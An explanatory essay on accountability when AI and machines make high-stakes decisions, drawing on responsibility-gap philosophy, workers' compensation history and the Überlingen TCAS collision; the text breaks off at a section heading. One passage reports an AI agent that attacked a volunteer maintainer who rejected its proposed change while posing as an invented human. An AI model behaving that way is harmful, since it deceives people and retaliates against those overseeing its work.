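# How responsibility for high-stakes decisions could move from people to AI systems: precedents and conditions

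## What it means for responsibility to move

A person who makes a bad decision in a serious matter can usually expect to answer for it. A driver who hits a pedestrian may owe damages, a surgeon may lose a licence, and an official may have to explain a ruling to a tribunal. Software now makes or shapes many such decisions in lending, medicine, transport and war. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about who or what takes on the human decision-maker's duties when a machine decides, and whether those duties can be transferred at all. Parts of this problem arose earlier with factory machinery and aircraft instruments, and societies settled them in quite different ways.

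The best-known answer is that computers cannot take on responsibility. It appears on a page supposedly from an internal IBM training course in 1979, which says that "A computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the page to a Twitter post from February 2017. Someone had found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, but this proves little because branch offices often produced material that nobody archived. The date and source are known only from a photograph and one person's account, yet *AI decision-making* (Bonderud), an article on IBM's own website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979".

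People who studied the photograph also made out text showing through the paper, which a thread on the forum Metabunk, *IBM*, reproduces. If they read it correctly, the course treated authority, responsibility and accountability as separate things. The computer had whatever authority its social environment granted, a responsibility to perform as the programmer directed, and accountability "none whatsoever". The famous line makes authority depend on accountability. A participant in the thread objected that whoever delegates authority to the tool is certainly accountable. If that is right, a machine could decide while people answered for it, so the line's conclusion does not follow.

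### Four things under one word

"Responsibility" covers at least four things. Decision authority is the right to have one's decision carried out, whether or not one answers for it afterwards. Answerability is the duty to explain a decision to those affected and to a body that can judge it. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in which this body can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. Civil liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm. Criminal liability is exposure to punishment, and professional penalties such as losing a licence can be grouped with it.

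Blame, the moral judgement that someone did wrong, accompanies all four. It may not match what a court would find.

An invented case shows how different parties can hold the four kinds of responsibility. A doctor reads a patient's biopsy as clear and refuses treatment, but the patient has cancer. In the traditional arrangement, the doctor makes the decision, must explain the reading to the patient and a review panel, pays damages, and can be punished by a regulator.

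If the hospital lets a diagnostic program make the final decision, so that a "clear" result ends the case, decision authority has moved to the program. But the hospital's rules can still require the same doctor to account for the refusal, the doctor can still owe the damages, and the regulator can still discipline the doctor for relying on the program.

In another case, the doctor makes the decision after consulting the program and agreeing with it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes a doctor in roughly this position, who cannot explain a diagnosis because the way the program separates positive from negative cases is hidden from its users and, to a large extent, from its designers. The doctor still decides, is liable for damages and risks losing the licence, but can no longer explain the diagnosis, and nobody else has taken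 over that task.

Payment is probably the easiest part of responsibility to separate from the rest. If a national fund compensates every patient harmed by a mistaken reading, the doctor still decides, explains and risks punishment, but no longer pays. A legislature could also remove only the risk of punishment, by shielding any doctor who follows an approved program from prosecution and discipline. The doctor would still have to decide, explain and owe compensation for mistakes.

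### Where the parts can go

A hospital can give a machine decision authority simply by acting on its output. Machines are poorly suited to the other three parts of responsibility: answering for a decision, being punished for it and paying compensation. A program can print reasons, but it can't face consequences if a review panel finds them poor. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook edited by Nathalie Smuha, argues that punishing something makes sense only if the punishment can affect it physically or mentally. That condition is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds them morally responsible for the damage they do. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, argues that social punishment is only a means to an end, and that people can monitor and correct software far more invasively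 than they can correct one another. This is a good point about preventing future mistakes, but correcting the software doesn't give an explanation or money to a patient who has already been harmed. A machine also can't pay compensation unless the law makes it a legal person, meaning something that can own property, sue and be sued.

A company can take on much more of the responsibility, whether it is the developer that builds the system or the deployer that uses it. In the biopsy case, these are a software firm and a hospital. Either can explain itself through its staff, pay damages and be fined, but neither can be imprisoned. An insurance pool can only take over the duty to pay damages.

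Finally, responsibility can end up with nobody. Nguyen and colleagues examine an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). An agent proposed a change to a software project, and attacked the volunteer who maintained the project after he or she rejected it. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its human operator. That left only the agent to hold responsible, and it could neither pay nor suffer a penalty.

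### The legal rules that route payment

Under negligence law, someone is liable only if they are shown to have failed to take reasonable care. The refused patient would have to prove, for instance, that the hospital adopted the program without adequate testing. The outcome then depends largely on who defines "reasonable". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that courts in medical cases have been moving away from relying only on the profession's own experts, whose opinions may be too conservative or serve the profession's interests.

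Strict liability makes a party pay for harm even if it took proper care. The injured person usually still has to prove what caused the harm and, in a product claim, that the product was defective.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits at work. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, retell a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, but the employer pays for the lost lives and property. Because a program is not an employee, a patient who could have sued a hospital for its doctor's mistake may need a different legal route when a program makes the mistake.

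Insurance spreads the cost over everyone who pays premiums. Under liability insurance, the insurer pays what the policyholder owes, so a court or a settlement must first establish that the policyholder owes something. No-fault compensation removes that step, and a fund or insurer pays the injured person without determining who was to blame.

### The responsibility gap

These rules all depend on there being a party to apply them to. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that with learning machines there may be no party who can fairly be held responsible.

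He began with ordinary machines, where a simple rule works. The operating manual specifies what the device will do and thereby hands control of it from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because explosions are no part of what anyone understands a candle to do. From there the argument goes roughly as follows:

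1. Holding a person responsible for an outcome is just only if the person had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on after it has left the factory, so the manufacturer can neither predict nor prevent a particular act.
3. The operator often cannot control it either, because the machine has better information than any supervisor or works too fast for one.
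4. For a growing class of harms, then, nobody has enough control, and holding the manufacturer or the operator responsible would be unjust.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, because no person could foresee or control what it did.

Matthias supported the second step with the example of an adaptive lift in an office tower. The lift learns traffic patterns by trial and error, and it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but the system has to make errors to learn, and no engineer could have predicted this one. For the third step, he used a program that looks for lung cancer cells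 in biopsies. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each result would close the gap, but the program is meant for places that have no experienced pathologist.

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, and the argument looks weaker once the four parts are separated. Control is a plausible condition for blame and, mostly, for punishment, but it has never been a general condition for payment, as strict liability shows. Matthias himself observed that when a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society spreads the cost through means such as taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. He also dismissed statistical prediction, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their optimum does not establish who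 is responsible for one that doesn't. But an insurer needs exactly that kind of failure rate to set a premium. Answerability also partly survives, because a manufacturer that could not foresee a given error can still explain why it released the machine and how it tested it. That leaves a serious gap in blame and punishment for particular outcomes, though a narrower one than Matthias concluded.

Some philosophers deny that technology has opened a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) therefore rejects both the pessimists who want to halt AI systems and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. On this view, people's practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new kinds of machines.

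Peter Königs argues that responsibility gaps may occur but need not worry us much. In his view, a manufacturer, programmer or operator who was negligent, reckless or malicious is blameworthy however autonomous the machine was, so a gap can open only where everyone took proper care. Champagne disputes this on two grounds in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025). First, assigning responsibility is good, so being unable to assign it is bad by definition, much as a calamity is. That may be true, but it does not settle how bad a given gap is. Second, nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does, so Königs is asking engineers for the impossible. Here Champagne relies on a strict, "free-will-like" sense of autonomy, and grants that no one has yet built such a robot. For a diagnostic program or an adaptive lift, Königs seems to have the stronger argument, because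 the people who release an unpredictable system generally know that it is unpredictable and control whether it is released.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think both sides define the problem too narrowly, and they identify four gaps. The culpability gap is the one Matthias described. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain to each other why they acted as they did. A public accountability gap opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works. The fourth concerns the duty to prevent harm. Engineers, managers and users may not know they have this duty, or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. Compensation schemes do not address most of these gaps, and a rich company can pay and continue as before.

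Their remedy is to design the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines for what they call meaningful human control, which has two conditions. "Tracking" requires the arrangement to respond to the reasons of the people whose reasons ought to count. "Tracing" requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can and cannot do, to know that they must answer for it, and to be able to do so. A commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission that kills civilians would be such a person and could fairly be blamed. Tracing is a demanding condition, but an organisation can easily appear to meet it by putting someone's name on a form.

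### Too many people, or the wrong one

Responsibility can also disappear when every contributor is human and every machine is simple. Political theorists, starting with Dennis Thompson in 1980, call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody can say who is responsible for how much of it. The chapter in Smuha's handbook illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person had not checked them, and the ship's design had weaknesses. Several people were responsible for the disaster, but it was difficult to work out their shares. Investigation and better records can help with that problem, but not with a true responsibility gap, where there are no shares to work out.

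Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996 and placed it among four barriers to accountability, which Nguyen and colleagues summarise. The second barrier is the bug, which lets people attribute harm to unintended technical error. The third is scapegoating, in which people blame a convenient target, and the computer is often the most convenient. The fourth is that firms claim the benefits of owning software while disclaiming responsibility for the harm it does. All four could arise in the biopsy case, where other hospitals supplied the training images, the developer's engineers set the threshold for a "clear" result, the purchasing office accepted a contract that disclaims errors, and the doctor was told that the computer had found nothing.

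Better standards and audits might lower these barriers. But Nguyen and colleagues argue that in some arrangements no amount of effort will lower them, because no party able to answer for the decision is present, and the arrangement itself has to change. They checked OpenClaw against a list of 20 such conditions and found 17. OpenClaw is a single system with a notorious incident already on record, so the count is weak evidence of how common such arrangements are.

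Confusion about responsibility is sometimes useful to somebody. Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for cases where a person who is responsible for a matter avoids having to account for it by bringing in another process and presenting it as neutral or reliable. In their example, a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject hands the question to a committee picked to abolish it, then points to the committee when colleagues complain. People can use an algorithm in the same way.

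Blame can also fall on a person who had very little control. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that responsibility passes to whoever accepts an output and acts on it, because the recipient was free to refuse. In the biopsy case that is the doctor. But suppose the hospital expects the doctor to approve a reading every ten seconds and asks for a written justification of every disagreement. The doctor then has hardly any of the decision authority they formally hold, yet their signature is on the file when the missed cancer comes to light. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in Elish's metaphor the human absorbs the damage and the technology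 and the company behind it are protected.

Anyone comparing real transfers of responsibility can put the same four questions to each.

- **What moved?** A company that announces it "takes responsibility" may be offering money and nothing more.
- **Where did it go?** The parts may have gone to different places, and one of them may have gone nowhere.
- **What made people accept it?** They may have seen fewer accidents or got their money faster, or they may never have had a say.
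- **Who was left worse off?** It could be an injured person who is paid and never told why, or an operator who lost the control and kept the blame.

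## Workplace accidents: from personal fault to compulsory insurance

Injuries in factories and mines were probably the first large class of machine-related harms for which governments required compensation regardless of fault. Starting with Germany in 1884, industrial countries replaced lawsuits over an employer's carelessness with fixed payments that the employer had to fund. These laws shifted the duty to pay but changed little else, since managers still decided how fast the machines ran and inspectors could still prosecute them for leaving a blade unguarded.

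### What an injured worker had to prove

For most of the nineteenth century, a worker in Britain or the United States who wanted compensation had to show that the employer had been negligent. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, describe how this worked in America. The employer had to hire competent people, supply safe equipment and warn of dangers. The worker had to prove that the employer had neglected one of these duties and that the neglect had caused the injury. A worker who managed this could in theory recover all lost wages and medical expenses, plus something for pain and suffering. But any one of three defences defeated the claim:

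- Under the fellow servant rule, the employer owed nothing if a co-worker had caused the accident. A miner hurt in a roof fall had no claim if a colleague had propped the roof badly.
- Under assumption of risk, workers bore the ordinary dangers of the job and any unusual ones they had knowingly accepted. A steeplejack who tripped and fell off a steeple would probably get nothing.
- Under contributory negligence, workers lost the claim if their own carelessness had helped to cause the accident, as when a motorman took a bend too fast and hit a wall.

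The fellow servant rule dates only from the 1840s. As the U.S. Supreme Court later described it, judges reasoned that a coworker's carelessness was an ordinary risk of the job and that wages presumably already reflected it.

The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner have defended the three rules as an efficient way to prevent accidents. They argue that a worker who cannot sue over a colleague's carelessness has a reason to report it, and that a worker who accepts a dangerous job can demand higher pay and spend the difference on insurance. The insurance part of this argument doesn't fit the evidence well. Fishback and Kantor (2000) report in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* that the insurer Aetna capped accidental-death cover for coal miners at as little as $250, while a physician could buy $10,000.

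Few disputes reached a verdict. In Minnesota, 89% of fatal cases settled out of court. A final decision could take four years, and the witnesses often worked for the defendant.

One such settlement followed the death of Jim Hurd, a Virginia coal miner whose case Fishback and Kantor (2000) retell in *Framing the Issues*. In 1916 slate fell from the roof of a mine entryway and killed him. The company had a duty to keep the entryway safe, so its lawyers expected to lose in court. Hurd's brother asked for $8,000, and the company settled for $2,500. If the slate had fallen in Hurd's own work area, where he or a colleague should have propped the roof, his widow and children might have received one or two hundred dollars, or nothing.

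Across eight samples of fatal accidents from this period, about 44% of families received nothing from the employer. The share ranged from 22% in Minnesota to 61% in Illinois. The average payment, including families who got nothing, was a little over half a year's earnings.

According to Fishback and Kantor's figures, surveys of the causes of accidents found the employer at fault in between 0.2% and 47.8% of cases. A strict application of the law would therefore have left more than half of the families with nothing, which suggests that the three defences did not deprive most families of money the law owed them. Employers paid more often than the law strictly required, but they usually paid little.

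### How accidents became a statistical risk

In France, too, injured workers had to prove the employer's personal fault under the Civil Code of 1804. François Ewald argues in *The Birth of Solidarity* that the scale of industrial injury eventually overwhelmed this system. A factory accident often involved so many workers, managers and machines that a court could not identify one person's failure as the cause. In the *Teffaine* case of 1896, France's highest civil court held employers liable, without proof of fault, for injuries caused by things in their possession. Two years later, Parliament took these cases almost entirely out of the courts with a law that compensated workers automatically for what it called "professional risk".

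Ewald argues more broadly that insurance changed how people understood accidents. A single accident looks like the result of something somebody did or failed to do. But among many thousands of workers, accidents happen at a fairly regular rate, so an insurer can price them without knowing who will get hurt or why.

The expected cost of compensation can be calculated from accident rates without considering who was at fault. In a typical year during this period, a thousand American manufacturing workers suffered roughly two deaths, ten permanent injuries such as the loss of a hand or an eye, and 120 injuries that kept them off work for longer than a short waiting period. From rates like these, Fishback and Kantor estimate that New Jersey's 1911 compensation law would have cost an insurer $8.81 per worker per year, or 1.19% of the worker's earnings.

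The historian Julia Moses (2018) finds a similar change of view in Britain, Germany and Italy. Reformers, legal theorists and groups of workers and employers came to see accidents as foreseeable risks of the work. They also came to doubt that workers could know about every danger of a job, let alone consent to it, which undercut the idea that workers had assumed the risk.

The laws that followed differed in whether they required insurance and whether workers could still sue. Germany's law of 1884 made insurance compulsory. Employers in each industry had to join an association that collected their contributions and paid the claims. Sickness funds, to which workers also contributed, covered the first thirteen weeks. Workers could no longer sue their employer unless the employer had caused the injury deliberately. Britain's Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 made the individual employer liable,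 at first only in certain dangerous trades, and did not require insurance. British workers could still choose to sue instead if the employer had been personally negligent, so compensation without fault did not depend on workers giving up the right to sue.

Ewald explains well how people came to think of accidents in this way, but he is less convincing on why employers accepted the 1898 law. The order of events in France suggests that they simply wanted the predictable costs it offered. *Teffaine* had already exposed them to liability without fault in the courts, where damages had no fixed limit.

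### The bargain, as New York wrote it

New York passed a compulsory law for eight dangerous occupations in 1910, modelled on the British act. A state commission had found that the old system was wasteful, caused antagonism and left the cost of serious accidents with the workers least able to bear it. In *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co* (1911), the New York Court of Appeals acknowledged the strength of these arguments but struck the law down. The judges objected that making employers who had done nothing wrong pay for other people's injuries was "taking the property of A and giving it to B". They also objected that the law did nothing for safety, since it gave employers no new duties in running their businesses. In their view, anyone who wanted such a rule would have to persuade the people to change the constitution. *Workmen's Wage and the Constitution* (The Atlantian, 1911) reported that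 even conservative journals regretted the decision.

New Yorkers amended their constitution in 1913, and workers became eligible for compensation under a broader law in July 1914. That September Jacob White, a night watchman who guarded tools and materials for a new railway station, died in an accident at work. The state commission awarded compensation to his widow, and the railroad appealed, arguing that the law took its property without due process. In *New York Central Railroad Company v. Sarah White* (1917), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the widow.

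The justices reasoned that a worker's lost earning power was a business expense, just like the cost of repairing broken machinery. The *Ives* judges had considered the same comparison and rejected it as a legal argument. The justices added that innkeepers, carriers and owners of mischievous animals had long faced some form of liability without fault, and that even a blameless employer had to pay when an employee negligently injured a stranger.

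Both sides gave something up. Workers lost the chance of full damages, and employers lost every defence that depended on fault.

| | Negligence suit | New York's law of 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker has to show | The employer's negligence, and that it caused the injury | That the accident arose out of and in the course of the job |
| Effect of the worker's own carelessness | Can defeat the claim | None, unless the worker intended the harm or drunkenness was the only cause |
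| Amount | All financial losses, plus pain and suffering | Medical treatment and a scheduled share of lost earnings, or a death benefit for dependants |
| Who decides | A court, usually with a jury | A state commission, with appeals on questions of law only |
| Right to sue the employer | Yes | No, provided that the employer has secured the payments |

The last row shows the main means of enforcement. Employers had to insure with a state fund or a private insurer, or prove that they could pay claims themselves. If they did neither, an injured worker could sue for full damages, and the employer lost all three old defences. The law gave workers nothing for pain, and the justices acknowledged that the worker alone must bear the physical suffering.

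The justices also questioned, without deciding, whether a state could abolish workers' right to sue without providing an adequate substitute. That doubt bears on any later law that shields a decision-maker from lawsuits without providing another way to compensate the injured.

Forty-three states adopted compensation laws between 1911 and 1921. Missouri's voters rejected compensation laws in 1920, 1922 and 1924 before approving one in 1926, according to Fishback's overview of the programme's history. Most states left out farm labourers and domestic servants. Railroad workers in interstate commerce still have to prove negligence, although the three defences no longer apply to them.

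### Who gained, and who paid

Bereaved families fared much better under the new laws. In a 1915 survey of families who had lost a worker in an industrial accident, only 2.9% in Ohio and 9.4% in Connecticut had received nothing. In most of those cases the death had probably not happened at work, or the worker had been drunk or had caused the accident on purpose. Families who received money under negligence law had got about one year's earnings on average, while the new death benefits in most states were worth between about two and eight years' earnings.

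Comparisons that include non-fatal injuries are rougher, but they also show that payments rose. Wisconsin employers paid injured workers about 25 cents for every $100 of wages in 1906 and 82 cents in 1913, after the law changed. Overall, Fishback and Kantor estimate that the new system paid 1.7 to 4 times as much as the old one.

The gains were uneven, as Hurd's case shows. If he had died in 1919, after Virginia's law took effect, his family would have received $100 for the funeral and half his wages, up to $10 a week, for 300 weeks. Discounted at 5%, that is worth at most about $2,700, hardly more than the $2,500 the company paid. A family with a strong legal case might gain little or even lose, especially if it would have fought for a full award. Families gained most when the death was caused by the worker's own carelessness or a colleague's, or was nobody's fault.

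Workers paid for part of this compensation through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor compared wages across states and years, before and after each law. Hourly earnings were about 2.2% lower in coal mining and 1.6% lower in the lumber industry under compensation laws. Coal employers seem to have recovered roughly their whole insurance cost. Wages in the unionised building trades showed no clear drop, perhaps because the unions could resist one.

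Fishback and Kantor argue that workers supported a benefit that came out of their own wages because it was insurance they could not otherwise buy. Only 10% of the working-class households in a federal survey of 1917–1919 held an accident policy. Many relied on savings, which an accident early in a career would quickly exhaust. Households in states with higher accident benefits saved noticeably less, as one would expect if people had been saving for accidents they couldn't insure against. This evidence is indirect, but it fits what insurers were offering at the time.

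Employers wanted more certainty about the cost of accidents. In *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930* (1996), Fishback and Kantor argue that accident risks rose in the first decade of the twentieth century while legislatures and courts weakened employers' legal defences. Employers began to fear large jury awards. They also resented how little of their money reached injured workers, since insurers paid out only 25% to 40% of liability premiums to them. Insurers found it easier to judge the risks of a factory than those of an individual labourer, and they supported the laws as long as the state did not take over the business, as it did in several states.

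This story of mutual gain may make the reform look smoother than it was. The three groups fought bitterly over benefit levels and state insurance funds. In New York, according to one historian whom Fishback and Kantor quote, the unions' success in toughening liability law "frightened employers" into considering compensation at all. French employers had come under similar pressure after *Teffaine*. In both places, employers accepted payment without fault once they had started to lose under the fault system.

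### The effect on safety

The usual objection to paying workers without proof of fault is that it weakens deterrence. An employer whose insurer pays every claim may have less reason to fix a dangerous machine, and workers who can count on compensation may take more risks. The standard reply is that insurers can charge more to employers with worse accident records, a practice called experience rating. If guarding a blade costs less than the extra premium, the employer has a reason to guard it whether or not anyone could prove negligence.

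The early American evidence supports both the objection and the reply, but in different industries. James Chelius studied deaths from machinery accidents in 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that compensation laws reduced them. David Buffum reanalyzed the data, found smaller effects under some statistical assumptions, and could not rule out that there was no effect. In coal mining, Fishback found that compensation laws were associated with a 28% rise in the rate of fatal accidents, and Buffum found a 19% rise in a separate sample.

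Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent accidents cheaply. Factory owners could fit guards over gears, and a foreman could watch a whole floor. A coal miner worked in a remote chamber and was paid by the ton. Stopping to prop the roof cost him income, and under the new law his family would receive compensation for an accident even if he hadn't propped it. The company would have needed many supervisors to check every chamber, so it paid the claims instead.

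They conclude that miners were not worse off, because they chose to trade safety for higher earnings. That seems hasty, since it assumes that the miners judged the danger accurately, which many reformers doubted. Also, a miner's widow and children had no part in the choice.

Counts of non-fatal injuries cannot settle the matter. In the *Appendixes* to their book, Fishback and Kantor (2000) note that official records showed two to ten times as many serious non-fatal accidents after the laws passed, because workers now had a reason to report them. Modern studies have the same problem. Most find more non-fatal injuries when benefits are higher, but some of the increase may come from better reporting, and at least one study found that compensation reduces deaths.

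Experience rating was also less precise than the argument for it suggests. Insurers in the early twentieth century could compare industries fairly well, but they adjusted premiums for individual firms more crudely. This was probably unavoidable for small workshops. A small workshop may go years without a serious accident through care or luck, and an insurer can't easily tell which, so it can't reward the care.

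### New Zealand and the missing reckoning

The case against using fault to decide which factory workers are compensated may apply to everyone who is injured. The English legal scholar Patrick Atiyah argued this in *Accidents, Compensation and the Law* (1970), mostly with examples from road traffic. By one estimate he used, there are 122 near misses for every crash, so a driver who has to pay for a crash may have been no more careless than many others who were luckier. The wrongdoer's insurer or employer usually pays anyway. Under a fault system, someone hurt in an accident that was nobody's fault gets nothing, while someone largely to blame for their own injury can recover part of the loss if another person was also at fault. Atiyah wanted a state compensation scheme to replace personal injury suits, though by 1997 he had changed his mind and thought people should buy their own insurance.

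New Zealand went further than any other country in this direction. A royal commission led by the judge Owen Woodhouse recommended a national scheme in 1967, and it began in April 1974. It covers accidental injuries at work, on the road, at home and on the sports field, and replaces most of an injured earner's lost income. Levies on employers, earners and vehicle owners pay for it, along with general taxation. In exchange, nobody can sue for compensatory damages over an injury that the scheme covers. The scheme excludes most illness, so someone who cannot walk after a fall may receive far more than someone with the same disability from a stroke.

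Critics of such schemes say that a lawsuit offers more than money. A plaintiff can force the other side to produce documents and answer questions, and a judge may say publicly that someone did wrong. A compensation office does neither, because fault doesn't affect the payment. This is a real loss of answerability, although the old system provided less of it than these critics imply. Hurd's family, like most, settled, and no court commented on the mine.

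Criminal law is supposed to fill the gap. Compensation schemes generally leave criminal liability in place, and New Zealand also forbids employers to insure against fines for breaking safety law, so a guilty company can't pass the punishment on to everyone who pays premiums. But a prosecutor, rather than the victims, now decides whether anyone has to answer for the accident.

An explosion at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in November 2010. A royal commission published a detailed account of the failures in 2012, and the authorities charged the company's former chief executive with safety offences. They dropped the charges in 2013 after his lawyers offered a payment of NZ$3.41 million to the families and the two survivors. The widow of one victim and the mother of another challenged the decision, and in 2017 New Zealand's Supreme Court ruled that the authorities had made an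 unlawful bargain to drop the prosecution in return for money.

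## Aircraft collision warnings: when the machine's order outranks the controller's

Since November 2003, international rules have required flight crews to obey a collision-warning computer when its orders contradict an air traffic controller's. Unlike accident compensation laws, which moved the duty to pay but left decisions with managers, this change moved a decision and little else. People and organisations still pay, face punishment and take the blame when aircraft collide.

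The computer is part of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The rule that its orders outrank the controller's followed two encounters in which one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. In the second encounter, the aircraft collided and 71 people died.

### How TCAS works

Controllers normally keep aircraft apart by radar and radio. TCAS is a last resort if that fails, and it needs no equipment on the ground. Every airliner carries a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when a radar interrogates it. A TCAS unit also interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. It works out another aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply, finds its bearing with a directional antenna, and reads its altitude from the reply.

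The unit uses successive replies to estimate how long the two aircraft have before they meet. *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System* (Ladkin, 2004) gives the basic formula as τ = R / (−dR/dt), the distance divided by the closing speed. Above 20,000 feet, the unit typically issues a traffic alert at 48 seconds and an order to manoeuvre, called a resolution advisory, at 35 seconds. Two jets 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 700 knots have about 36 seconds left.

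The traffic alert is a synthetic voice saying "traffic, traffic", and the crew look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre. Before issuing the advisory, the units in the two aircraft coordinate through their transponders and select opposite directions, so one crew hears "climb, climb" and the other "descend, descend". Each pilot should react within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, the unit calls for 2,500 feet per minute. Once the danger has passed, it announces "clear of conflict", and the crew return to the altitude the controller gave them.

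The basic system doesn't operate the aircraft's controls, so it has decision authority only to the extent that rules and training lead pilots to follow its orders.

### Two crews, two orders

On 31 January 2001, Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard, was climbing out of Tokyo towards the path of one of the airline's DC-10s, which was cruising at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller noticed the conflict when the aircraft were about 10 miles apart. He meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number, so he told the 747 to descend instead. At the same moment, TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

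The 747's captain descended. According to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin*, he could see the DC-10's vapour trail and believed the controller had taken all the traffic into account. The DC-10's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended at similar rates. About 36 seconds after the first advisories, the DC-10's pilots pulled up, the 747 dived, and the two passed an estimated 130 feet apart. The sudden movement embedded a drinks cart above the 747's cabin ceiling and injured 100 people on board.

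The planes would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Investigators calculated that if the 747 had climbed, it would have reached 37,800 feet, about 2,000 feet above where the DC-10 ended up. If the DC-10 had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the 747 would have passed more than 1,000 feet below it.

Seventeen months later, late on 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots had both been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was responsible for both.

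*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, describes the Zurich control room that night. Peter Nielsen was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, an arrangement managers had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone Zurich.

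| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both TCAS units issue a traffic alert. |
| 43 | Nielsen begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Their commander, an instructor, tells the pilot flying to go down. |
| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and the Boeing's crew begin to comply. |
| 33 | Another pilot in the Tupolev's cockpit points out the order to climb. The commander answers, "He is guiding us down." |
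| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back slightly, and the descent stops steepening. |
| 29 | Nielsen repeats his instruction. He then reports traffic at two o'clock, to the right, although the Boeing is to the left. |
| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down again. |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent. Nielsen does not hear them. |
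| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. The aircraft are less than 100 feet apart in height. |
| 0 | They collide at 34,890 feet. |

The recordings show that Nielsen, the controller, first told the Tupolev's crew to descend before TCAS issued its order to climb. Some retellings, including MiGFlug's *Überlingen* (2026), reverse that sequence. The crew had already committed to descending when TCAS contradicted Nielsen, and his second call came just as the pilot seemed to waver.

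The next table shows roughly how far apart in height the aircraft would have been under each combination. The figures for the descending Tupolev use its recorded altitude, and those for a climbing Tupolev assume that crews respond to TCAS in the standard way.

| | Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Boeing ignores TCAS and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs** | 1,500 feet | 700 feet |
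| **Tupolev obeys the controller and descends** | Collision | 1,100 feet |

Ladkin puts the lower right figure at about 600 feet, but the BFU's altitudes support the larger one. Either gap would have saved everyone. He concludes that TCAS was one of the causes of the collision, because without its order the Boeing would have stayed level. He is right, and the common claim that the system worked perfectly needs qualifying. The units did what their designers intended, but obeying one was safe only if the other crew also obeyed theirs.

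Nobody involved could tell which combination they were in. Neither crew knew for certain what the other would do. TCAS did not notify the ground, so Nielsen could learn of the advisories only from the pilots. The Boeing's crew first reported its advisory 23 seconds after it began, partly because Nielsen was talking to the Tupolev's crew.

The table also shows that always obeying the controller would have prevented this collision. But that rule fails when the controller has not noticed the conflict, which is the situation TCAS is designed for.

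### The rules in 2002

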